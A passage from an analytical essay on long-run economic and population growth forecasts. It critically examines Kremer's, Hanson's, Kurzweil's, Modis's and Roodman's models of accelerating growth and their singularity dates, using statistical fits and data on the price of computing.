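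### The population of AD 1

Kremer's best evidence for early acceleration comes from averages over very long periods. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The first increase in the growth rate is so large that it would remain even if the estimates contained big errors, although it could also reflect a single jump when people took up farming.

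The second increase depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1, which Kremer puts at 170 million. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the critique with Garfinkel, noted that a 1.5-fold error in that estimate would undo the increase. On Kremer's numbers, growth was 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% from then to 1500. With 255 million people in AD 1, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, a slowdown. An error of that size is quite possible, since the series Kremer reprints range from 133 to 300 million people at about that time. Christiano accepted that the period from AD 1 to 1500 is therefore weak evidence about acceleration.

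Garfinkel also estimated the exponent directly, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one date at a time. The estimate did not rise significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750. For data up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, the exponent became significantly positive, but mostly because of one period, 10,000 to 5000 BC, around the start of farming. With similar weights, Kremer found a significant relationship from 4000 BC onwards, but his data began a million years ago and so included the very slow growth of the Stone Age.

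Garfinkel's range for the exponent B excludes Kremer's value of 1. Roodman answered that 1 was the wrong value to test, because any B above 0 produces a singularity. His own estimate, for world output, was only about 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that he had sometimes argued against B = 1 as if that settled whether B was above 0. His range includes both steady exponential growth (B = 0) and hyperbolic growth with B = 0.5, so even if the figures were reliable, they would not show whether B is above 0.

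### One acceleration or a single step

Garfinkel suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a change in the growth process, in which a barrier fell or a new feedback began. In one version, from the economic historian Robert Allen, trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so building labour-saving machines was profitable, and the machines made further invention profitable. The process then spread to other countries. In Kremer's model, by contrast, the Industrial Revolution is part of the same growth curve as the Stone Age.

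Kremer's view has trouble explaining where invention happened. In the eighteenth century, China had something like thirty times as many people as Britain and, by many accounts, similar technology, but it produced very little invention. Kremer responds that ideas travel, so a country's technology doesn't depend on its own population, and that institutions can make one society much more inventive than another for centuries. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test against any record shorter than world history.

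Christiano defended continuous but noisy acceleration as the simpler account. The main alternative, developed by the economist Robin Hanson, divides history into periods of exponential growth and needs more parameters to fit the same data. It also fits poorly after 1500, when the data are best and the growth rate rose over several centuries. Christiano thought people take separate revolutions seriously mostly because of the kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts elsewhere.

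Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look gradual, and that world figures remain rough until surprisingly late. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%. He put more weight on how farming economies differed from industrial ones in their energy, law, education and use of science. Christiano thought a long list of differences made a sudden jump less likely, unless something caused them all to change together. Garfinkel thought historians do find them changing together, but admitted that the causal explanations are never quite satisfying.

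The choice matters less for forecasting than the length of the debate suggests. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice, at least one more jump is more likely than not, though less likely than a fitted hyperbola would imply. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, similarly thinks the historical case for explosive growth would be only somewhat weaker without smooth acceleration. However, forecasters could not date the next jump, because two jumps are far too few to show when a third would come.

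### Radiocarbon and Chinese records

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without relying on the *Atlas* by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. In the regional studies that Garfinkel read, population typically rises sharply within a few thousand years, often around the start of intensive farming, and then stays flat or falls. Population grew about as fast during these surges as it is usually estimated to have grown from AD 1 to 1500, which makes steady acceleration between the two periods unlikely.

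Christiano doubted the method because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. He also said that random but continuous growth often produces surges, and that researchers who date the start of "intensive farming" to the point where the curve turns up will always find that farming and faster growth began together. Garfinkel himself put the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one in three.

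China has better written records than most regions, and Christiano considered its population series the only one that could count as evidence by itself. In the figures Kremer reprints, China had 53 million people in AD 1 and 50 million in 800. The population more than doubled by 1200, fell by a quarter in the century of the Mongol conquests, and rose from 81 million in 1400 to 435 million in 1850. Christiano thought continuous acceleration with plenty of noise would fit these figures at least as well as a few exponentials. But Garfinkel attributes much of the later rise to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. According to estimates he cites, income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. If this is right, China's fastest population growth came more from a one-time transfer of plants than from a growing stock of Chinese inventions,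 and population was a poor measure of technical progress.

Later archaeological work has found more surges. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, used a worldwide radiocarbon database to reconstruct population in eight regions over up to 14,000 years. The largest shifts came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe and 2,300 in Australia. Within each region, growth came in waves lasting 365 years on average. In nearly all of these waves, the growth rate rose with population and then fell. Since this happened among hunter-gatherers as well as farmers, Lima and colleagues conclude that the feedback behind the Industrial Revolution had operated many times before.

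That conclusion is stronger than their method allows. They smoothed the data over 200 years and then fitted their model only to unbroken stretches of growth. A stretch that begins and ends with no growth must have a growth rate that rises and later falls, whatever the cause. Even if they are right about the feedback, it stopped within a few centuries each time, so their results support Kremer's mechanism better than his long curve. *A model of long-term population growth* (Freeman et al., 2024) describes a similar record, with long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, broken by declines and plateaus.

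Because the regional surges came at different times, the world total could accelerate fairly smoothly even if no region did. Totals can also hide progress. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming.

### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once. In his fuller version the adjustment takes time, and the acceleration eventually ends. While technology improved by a few hundredths of a percent a year, births easily kept up and income per person stayed near its old level. But with α at 2/3, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income from rising. World population growth has never much exceeded 2% a year, so once technology improves by more than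 about 0.7% a year, income must rise.

Richer people at first had more surviving children, and later they had fewer. The economists Kremer cites explain the decline by noting that when wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, and that parents also spend more on educating each child. Prosperity therefore slows population growth, without the crowding or famine that people feared in the 1960s.

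Once rising wealth no longer speeds up population growth, technological growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a given number of inventors always improves technology by the same percentage each year, a stable population produces steady exponential growth. If progress gets harder, the growth rate depends on how fast the number of inventors rises. In one of Kremer's examples, technology improves by 2% a year while population grows by 1%. If population stopped growing, technical progress would gradually slow towards zero.

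Alexander, who credits Christiano with most of the argument, thinks AI could restore the broken link between economic output and the number of researchers. If machines can do research, a richer society can build more researchers even if its people have few children, and building a machine takes much less time than raising and educating a person. But research capacity would still have to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and population estimates for 5000 BC can't show whether it would.

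Christiano expects the change to look gradual in the statistics even if the automated part of the economy grows extremely fast. If that part doubles every year or two, it adds around 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and 10 points a year or two later.

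## Hanson's sequence of exponential growth periods

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out in detail the idea that growth jumps from one steady rate to another. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the last two million years into a few long periods, each with a constant doubling time. This sequence fitted the record better than a hyperbola did. Hanson then calculated that the economy would double every week or two in the next period if that period differed from the present one as much as past periods had differed from each other.

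Hanson first wrote the paper in September 1998 and revised it repeatedly. The May 2000 revision has detailed results for two models, and the December 2000 revision has a slightly different forecast.

### The data

In May 2000 Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, which he measured as the number of people it could support at a subsistence income. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had converted population estimates into output estimates by assuming that faster-growing populations had higher incomes per person. The ancient figures therefore have the same weaknesses as Kremer's population data.

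For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. With roughly 4 million people in 10,000 BC, these imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years in the first period and 250,000 years in the second. The similar doubling times suggest steady growth, but they rest on three estimates, and the genetic study Hanson relied on concluded only that it could not reject exponential growth.

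The modern figures include a large upward adjustment for new kinds of goods. DeLong (1998) estimated that three quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. Spread evenly over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times from DeLong's series without the adjustment. Output doubled in the 15 years to 1975 and again in the 20 years to 1995, and the next doubling took even longer.

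### A sum of exponentials

Hanson's first model adds several exponentials together:

Y(t) = c₁ · 2^(t/d₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/d₂) + …

Each d is a doubling time, and each c sets the size of its term at a chosen date. The slowest-growing term starts out far larger than the others, so total output at first grows at its rate. A faster-growing term eventually overtakes it, and the growth rate of total output rises to the faster rate and stays there until an even faster-growing term overtakes that one.

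With four terms, the average error was 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and became infinite in 2004, four years after the data ended. With B = 1, this curve implies growth of 25% a year in 2000, several times the real rate.

Three of the four terms correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other, which doubles every 58 years, has no obvious meaning. Hanson thought the model needed it only because growth sped up more gradually between 1700 and 1900 than a plain sum of exponentials allows. Without it, the fit was visibly much worse.

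### Gradual and abrupt transitions

His second model drops the unexplained term and lets the data determine how gradual each transition is. It combines an old economy X and a new economy Z by a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, Y is the sum of X and Z. For any a, the growth rate of Y is an average of the growth rates of X and Z, weighted in proportion to X^a and Z^a. The weight shifts to the new economy almost as soon as Z overtakes X if a is large, but takes many of the new economy's doubling times to shift if a is close to zero.

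| Growth period | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, combined form | Larger than the old economy from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the combined form, which had an average error of 1.7%. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, the weight of farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or less than three farming doublings. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise by the same amount, from roughly 1805 to 2235, or nearly seventy industrial doublings. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while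 industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools.

The world economy had therefore never reached the 6.3-year doubling time. In this model, all of modern history is part of the transition, and output in 2000 was doubling about every 14 years. The two models fit the past almost equally well, but in one the industrial economy is already growing at nearly its full rate, while in the other its growth rate should still roughly double.

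### Drawing the next period

Hanson assumes that the next jump in growth rate will come from the same distribution as the past jumps. To have more than two past jumps, he added an earlier period in which the brains of the largest-brained animals doubled in size about every 34 million years. He then estimates the next doubling time by dividing the current doubling time, 6.3 years, by the size of a past jump.

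| Past jump | Growth became faster by | Next doubling time if the jump recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | about 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, it would grow by a factor of almost seven million in a year. In his illustration, the new period first has a noticeable effect on growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

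The forecast looks precise only because it rests on so few cases. If the sizes of jumps, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve, the standard 95% range for a fourth jump gives doubling times from about three days to two months. That range relies partly on animal brain size, which, as Hanson admits, isn't economic output. With only the two economic jumps, the same calculation gives a range from no speed-up at all to a doubling time of about an hour.

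The choice of model matters just as much. The four-term sum gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, because it splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller jumps. Reducing the average error from 1.8% to 1.7% is far too small an improvement to justify choosing a doubling time of weeks over one of years, given that published estimates of world population in AD 1 differ by more than a factor of two.

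To estimate when the next jump would occur, Hanson assumed that output grows by a similar factor in each period. In the combined form, industry had already raised output more than nine doublings above what farming alone would have produced, compared with 8.9 for hunting and 7.6 for farming. The next period should therefore have begun in 1976 or 1996. The comparison with brain growth gave 2072, the only date still in the future.

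Hanson then counted the doublings of the new term only from when it becomes the larger one. This moved the projected dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the second was more attractive in 2000 because its dates had not passed. The second method's dates depend on industry becoming the larger term in 2020. When Hanson refitted the model only to data up to 1900, that date moved to about 2060, which would push the earliest of the three projections past 2100.

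The forecast also changed between versions. In a June 1998 email in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a doubling time of one month to four years, starting within about fifty years. In May 2000 he wrote that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the December revision (Hanson, 2000), he wrote that the world "could see" such a change and that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years". Karnofsky quotes the "could see" passage in *A note on historical economic growth*.

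Hanson also suggested looking for the next period before it arrives, since its new economy should already exist on a small scale and be growing at the speed the whole economy will later reach. Scientific journals, for example, had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. His main candidate for the next period was computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years. An economy growing at that rate would take at least twenty times as long to double as in his preferred forecast. That rate fits the slower results of the four-term sum much better.

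### Tests on later and earlier data

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 by Roodman's figures, or rose about 2.3-fold with DeLong's allowance for new goods. The combined form's fitted values imply growth of about 5.4% a year over that period, enough to multiply output by 2.7. Doubling every 6.3 years would have multiplied it by eight, but that is too strict a test because the combined form has the economy only halfway through its transition in 2020. Under the combined form, growth should also have been speeding up towards nearly 12% a year, and it did not.

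The four-term sum did better than the combined form in Hanson's own test. Fitted to data up to 1900, it forecast 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold increase in DeLong's series. The combined form forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the transition too late, although its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly changed. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates. However, this is one test from one starting year, and industrial growth was already well under way by 1900. A forecaster in 1550 who knew only the farming rate would have expected output to grow by about 8% a century, but it doubled over the next two centuries.

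Hanson later sought archaeological support for his model in *Testing My Growth Model*, which argued that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did from 1600 to 1900. Many researchers had described a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson cited finds that pointed to gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. But the combined form he preferred in 2000 had an abrupt change to farming, concentrated within a few thousand years. Gradual change counts against that form, and would also be expected from a continuously accelerating curve.

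### The price of extra parameters

Both of Hanson's models have eight adjustable parameters. The four-term sum has four doubling times and four starting sizes, and the combined form has three doubling times, three starting sizes and two values of a. A hyperbola has at most three. More adjustable parameters nearly always produce a closer fit, whether or not the model is right.

Christiano pressed this point in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Someone who believes in a sequence of exponentials but doesn't know the doubling times in advance has to divide their probability among the possible values, so any particular combination starts with only a small share. Comparing the best-fitting combination with a hyperbola ignores this, since the best values are known only after looking at the data.

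The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for setting the penalty, adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each extra parameter. With 54 observations, five extra parameters add about 20 points to the penalty, while cutting the typical error from 10% to 1.8% improves the score by about 185. The rule assumes independent errors, but Hanson's are not independent, because output drifts above and below his curves for 500 to 1,500 years at a time. Even if the 54 estimates contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the improvement is about 34 points and the penalty 12. In both cases, the penalty is too small for the criterion to favor the smooth hyperbola that Hanson tested.

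Christiano was defending a different model, Roodman's version of hyperbolic growth, in which chance events alter the growth process. A lucky century brings forward everything after it, so the record can stray from the smooth curve for a long time. Christiano suggested simulating histories from such a model and fitting exponentials to them. He expected the exponentials to fit about as well as they fit the real record, in which case Hanson's close fit would not be evidence of separate periods.

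He also thought continuous acceleration would predict better than a sequence of exponentials if someone fitted both models at intervals of a century and scored their forecasts for the next hundred years. In his own attempts, sequences of exponentials forecast badly and needed different values for each population. He conceded that nobody on the other side had written down a formal model he could test without hindsight. Without that comparison, his case is a good reason to distrust Hanson's fit, but it doesn't establish that growth was continuous. Growth since 1990 is evidence against both sides, because it has also been slower than Roodman's model implies.

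### A series of jumps also reaches infinity

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds in DeLong's data that growth rates rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, as in a hyperbola with B = 1. Hanson's periods show nearly the same relationship. Output grew about 480-fold during the hunting period, and growth in the farming period was about 250 times faster. Output grew about 190-fold during the farming period, and growth in the next period was about 140 times faster. The growth rate is constant within each period, but from one period to the next it rose roughly as output to the power 0.9.

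One of Hanson's explanations for the jumps also resembles Kremer's theory. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy is large enough, or people in a larger economy may make more attempts to find one.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that a cascade of such revolutions would end in a singularity, even though growth within each period is exponential. Suppose, using Hanson's numbers, that each period lasts eight doublings and the next is 150 times faster. A period with a doubling time of 2.2 weeks would last about four months. The next would double every two and a half hours and last less than a day, and the one after that would last eight minutes. Infinitely many periods would therefore fit into little more than four months.

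Hanson forecast only one more period of faster growth. His only reason for stopping there was that he expected the economy to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next jump. The pattern he extrapolated from past jumps would otherwise continue forever, which he thought unreasonable.

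## Kurzweil's accelerating returns and the choice of what to count

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, rejects infinite growth, as Hanson does, but he expects acceleration to last long enough to transform humanity by 2045. His main evidence is the price of computing rather than economic output.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution and technology both use the methods found at one stage to build the next, so progress speeds up. He collected 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second each gave for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

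### A curve without a singularity

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the curve from two assumptions. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Together they make the growth rate of knowledge c₁ · c₂ · N. If spending is constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the result is a double exponential, which becomes enormous but never infinite. Kurzweil's fit to the twentieth-century machines is

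calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2045.

Sandberg points out that Kurzweil gives no reason why spending should grow at a fixed rate. If better technology also raised spending, the same equations would produce a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil writes in his appendix that better technology makes the economy grow, so his curve stays finite only because he left this feedback out. He did consider equations with a singularity, but found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

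Critics sometimes mistake Kurzweil's exponential growth for hyperbolic growth. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, starts from Kurzweil's claim that technology would double its progress in 14 years and again in the next seven. Bess keeps halving the interval, to 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on, and after about 27 years reaches an absurd doubling every eight hours. Intervals that halve in this way describe a hyperbola. Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken about 20 years at the rate of 2000. On those figures, successive repeats of that century's progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two intervals are close to Bess's, but the later ones shrink too slowly to converge on a singularity.

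### Where 2045 comes from

No date on the curve is special, so Kurzweil had to choose a level of computing and read off the year. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. By his formula, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2023 and the whole human race's in 2049. When he wrote, the world spent roughly one trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so the same spending in 2049 would buy a billion times the computing of all human brains.

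Other thresholds give other dates. The table uses his formula and keeps spending at a trillion dollars a year.

| A year's new computing, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 2055 |

Rising spending brings the dates forward. At $10 trillion a year, the billionfold level arrives in 2046, close to Kurzweil's date. He often says that even large errors in his estimate of the brain move his dates by only a few years, and under his formula he is right. But the same formula gives a billionfold increase no special significance compared with a millionfold or trillionfold one. AI Impacts asks why any particular event should happen when hardware passes the billionfold level, which Kurzweil's equations do not explain.

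### A chart that points at its own date

Kurzweil's other evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. *Countdown to Singularity* plots the time from each event to the next against how many years ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

A list of events can produce such a line merely because the person who compiled it remembers recent events in more detail. Suppose people always list events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before their own time. The table shows the lists they would make in 2000 and in 1800.

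| Years before the list was made | Years to the next event | Date in the list from 2000 | Date in the list from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 800 | 400 | 1200 | 1000 |
| 400 | 200 | 1600 | 1400 |
| 200 | 100 | 1800 | 1600 |
| 100 | 50 | 1900 | 1700 |

The two charts contain the same points, and each line leads to the year in which its compiler was working. This happens only when the listed events get closer together towards the time of writing. Events spaced a hundred years apart would lie on a flat line, so the axes alone do not cause it.

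If events were really converging on 2045, with each gap half the time left until then, a chart drawn in 2000 would show a gap of 72.5 years after an event a century old, instead of 50, and a gap of 27.5 years after an event ten years old, instead of 5. The line would flatten near the present. The difference is too small to see for events thousands of years old, so only the last few points help identify the date, and a line that stays straight to the end is evidence against 2045.

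The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before its publication. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on such axes can't validly be extended, that the chart shows only that progress accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. This is a sound reply to Drum, but it means the chart is not evidence for any date. It also leaves open whether the past acceleration is real. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly adds that anyone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

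In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar list and then questioned it. He found that the main chapters of human history begin 512, 256, 128 and so on lifetimes before 2040, counting a lifetime as 80 years. He then imagined a historian in 1525 who notes Western printing around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicts that history will converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suspects that people and history books give equal space to longer and longer periods as they go further back in time. Kurzweil drew on lists by several historians, but all were his contemporaries and would share this bias. Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963, also admits that he would like to live to see 2040.

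### Modis and the S-curve

Kurzweil took much of his milestone data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of his main critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis lists the weaknesses of the data. He had combined 302 events from 15 timelines into 28 milestones. One timeline came without dates, so he supplied them himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was a biology professor's class assignment.

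Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and that importance is the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Shorter gaps therefore mean more change. He fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the change per milestone. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, followed by infinite change within about two years. Change becomes infinite by a finite date because the curve is exponential in the number of milestones, so each gap is about half the one before. The logistic curve put the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

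In 2012 Modis saw no candidate for the milestone that the exponential curve predicted for 2009, and he preferred the logistic curve. The exponential's dates have now passed without infinite change, although he thought they could be off by more than 20 years. The logistic curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and whether it is doing better depends on who chooses the milestones. Someone who counts the AI of the 2020s has one well before then. Modis mentions an acquaintance who wanted Facebook included as the equal of the internet, and he wonders whether milestones only seem to be crowding together.

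In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) finds that a hyperbola fits Kurzweil's milestones best, so Kurzweil's milestone chart and his computing formula imply different kinds of growth. Korotayev treats the singularity date as a turning point, after which change will gradually slow.

Modis objects more broadly that growth in nature follows logistic curves. An exponential that starts out identical to a logistic curve exceeds it by only 1% when the logistic curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, by 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and by 100% at half the ceiling. Modis argues that a trend begins to affect society seriously only at about a tenth of its ceiling, and that any trend that already looks explosive therefore has perhaps seven to fourteen times its present size left to grow.

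The argument is circular, because a curve at a millionth of its ceiling also looks exponential, and computing had already changed society after growing by many factors of ten. Modis's own population curves show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. A logistic curve fitted to 1900–2009 is already levelling off, while one fitted to the period since the year 0 reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700.

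Modis also expects growth to slow when one technology nears its limit, before another takes over. He forecast a lull of about 20 years in microchips and operating systems, ending around 2030. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said he had already made the same point about S-curves. Relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and computing per dollar kept accelerating. He dismissed Modis's examples, such as car accidents, national output and the number of internet users, because none measures the power of an information technology.

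That is fair for the computing data, where Modis's lulls are hard to find. But Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that his law "applies to all of technology", whereas by 2012 he was defending it for the price and capacity of information technologies. Narrowing the law to measures that are still accelerating makes it much harder to refute.

### Longer records and newer chips

Statistical work supports Kurzweil's claim of past acceleration but not his choice of curve. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures: data storage, data transmission, calculating speed, and the cost of each. Five of the data series went back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the points that set a new record and allowed for correlated errors in neighbouring years.

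They could reject steady exponential growth in all six cases. They then compared three alternatives using the Bayesian information criterion. Two exponentials joined at a break did better than a hyperbola in five cases, and Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to choose between the models, and the dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite were too uncertain to use. If the model with a break is right, the pace of growth changed once, perhaps around the Second World War, and did not keep accelerating. The three curves are close together over the period covered by the data but diverge widely within a few decades after the data end.

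Recent price data suggest that computing power per dollar is growing more slowly than Kurzweil's formula requires. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips bought in early 2023 performed about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar, and those bought at the end of 2025 about 1.4 × 10^12. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles about every 21 months, while Kurzweil's formula requires doubling every 11 months in the same period. In 2008 The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* predicted a billionfold improvement in 25 years, but growth of 49% a year would produce about a 21,000-fold improvement in that time.

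Even if each bit-operation counts as one of Kurzweil's calculations, $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10^15 per second at the end of 2025. If that figure grows at a steady 49% a year, $1,000 would buy the computing of one human brain around the end of 2030 instead of 2023, and that of the whole human race in the late 2080s instead of 2049. Epoch AI's range puts the second date between 2075 and 2107. The three-year record doesn't show the acceleration in Kurzweil's formula, though it is short and growth could speed up again.

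The growth rate also depends on what counts as computing. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed at 32-bit precision, although AI developers typically use faster, less precise calculations. It leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling, as well as improvements in software. AI progress may not slow when chip progress does, because companies can buy more chips and write better programs.

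### A billion times what?

To call a total number of operations per second "a billion times all human intelligence", Kurzweil has to assume that what a system can achieve rises in proportion to its operations. The number of operations has a clear meaning at any size. Ten billion machines that each match one brain perform ten billion times as many operations as that brain. But if they all run the same program on the same problem, they find nothing that one of them would have missed.

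Kurzweil's own best example shows how loosely operation counts track the speed at which computers solve problems. He cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. An operation count would have included only the gain from faster processors.

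Kurzweil used the example to answer Modis, who had accused believers in the singularity of measuring intelligence by speed. Kurzweil has always said that enough hardware is necessary for human-level intelligence but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, though he also foresaw computers that learn by reading the world's books. But his dates come from the hardware curve, so they hold only if the software is ready by then.

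Kurzweil imagines that after machines reach human level, scientists will think a million times faster and make a century of progress in an hour. Some research would speed up that much, such as a proof that requires only thought, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. Modis objects instead that people will stop wanting more computing long before it reaches physical limits, as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. This objection is weaker, because a calculator has a single use and people keep finding new uses for computers.

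Kurzweil has not changed his forecast dates. The publisher's description of his 2024 book presents him as the forecaster who predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. Observers can check the 2029 forecast by giving machines the tasks that people do, but nobody has proposed a test that would distinguish a billionfold increase in intelligence from a millionfold one.

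## Roodman's model of world output and its date of 2047

David Roodman, then a researcher at a US grant-making foundation, arrived at a date of 2047 by extrapolating twelve thousand years of estimated world output to the point where it becomes infinite. This is almost the same date as Kurzweil's, but Roodman did not have to choose a level of computing as a threshold. His paper, written in 2020 and posted as a preprint in 2026, is the most careful statistical version of the hyperbolic forecast. Roodman fits a model that assigns probabilities to the possible paths of world output, rather than a single smooth curve, so he can also measure how badly the actual path fits.

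Roodman presents the forecast as an outside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished the inside view, a forecast based on the details of a case, from the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Someone planning a new kitchen takes the inside view by adding up the time for each job, and the outside view by asking how long other people's kitchens took. They found that adding an outside view makes forecasts more accurate. But there is only one world economy, so Roodman has to use its own past in place of similar cases.

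### Shocks that change later growth

Kremer treated the gap between his curve and the data in each period as a separate error. In hyperbolic growth, however, a shock also changes the growth that follows. Suppose a plague destroys a third of world output. With exponential growth, the economy is a third smaller but keeps growing at the old rate. With hyperbolic growth and B = 0.55, its growth rate also drops by a fifth, which lengthens the time to the singularity by a quarter, for example from 1,000 years to 1,250.

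Roodman therefore makes growth random at every moment. With Y for world output, his equation is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · Y^(1+B/2) dW

The term with s is ordinary hyperbolic growth. The term with δ, which is negative, represents steady decay as machines wear out and people lose skills. In the last term, dW is a new random shock at each instant, and σ sets how strong the shocks are. Because the shocks accumulate over time, the same equation covers both the 5,000 years between his first two estimates and the nine years between his last two.

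Replacing Y with X = 1/Y^B makes the equation much simpler. Without shocks or decay, X falls in a straight line, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. With shocks, X fluctuates around a falling path. The shocks to X weaken as it nears zero but the downward pull does not, so once X gets close to zero, it will almost certainly reach it.

Mathematicians had already solved the equation for X, which economists also use to model interest rates. Given output on one date, the solution gives the probability of each level of output on any later date, and the probability that output will have reached infinity by then. Roodman chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the historical figures as a whole most probable, with the probability of each figure calculated from the one before it.

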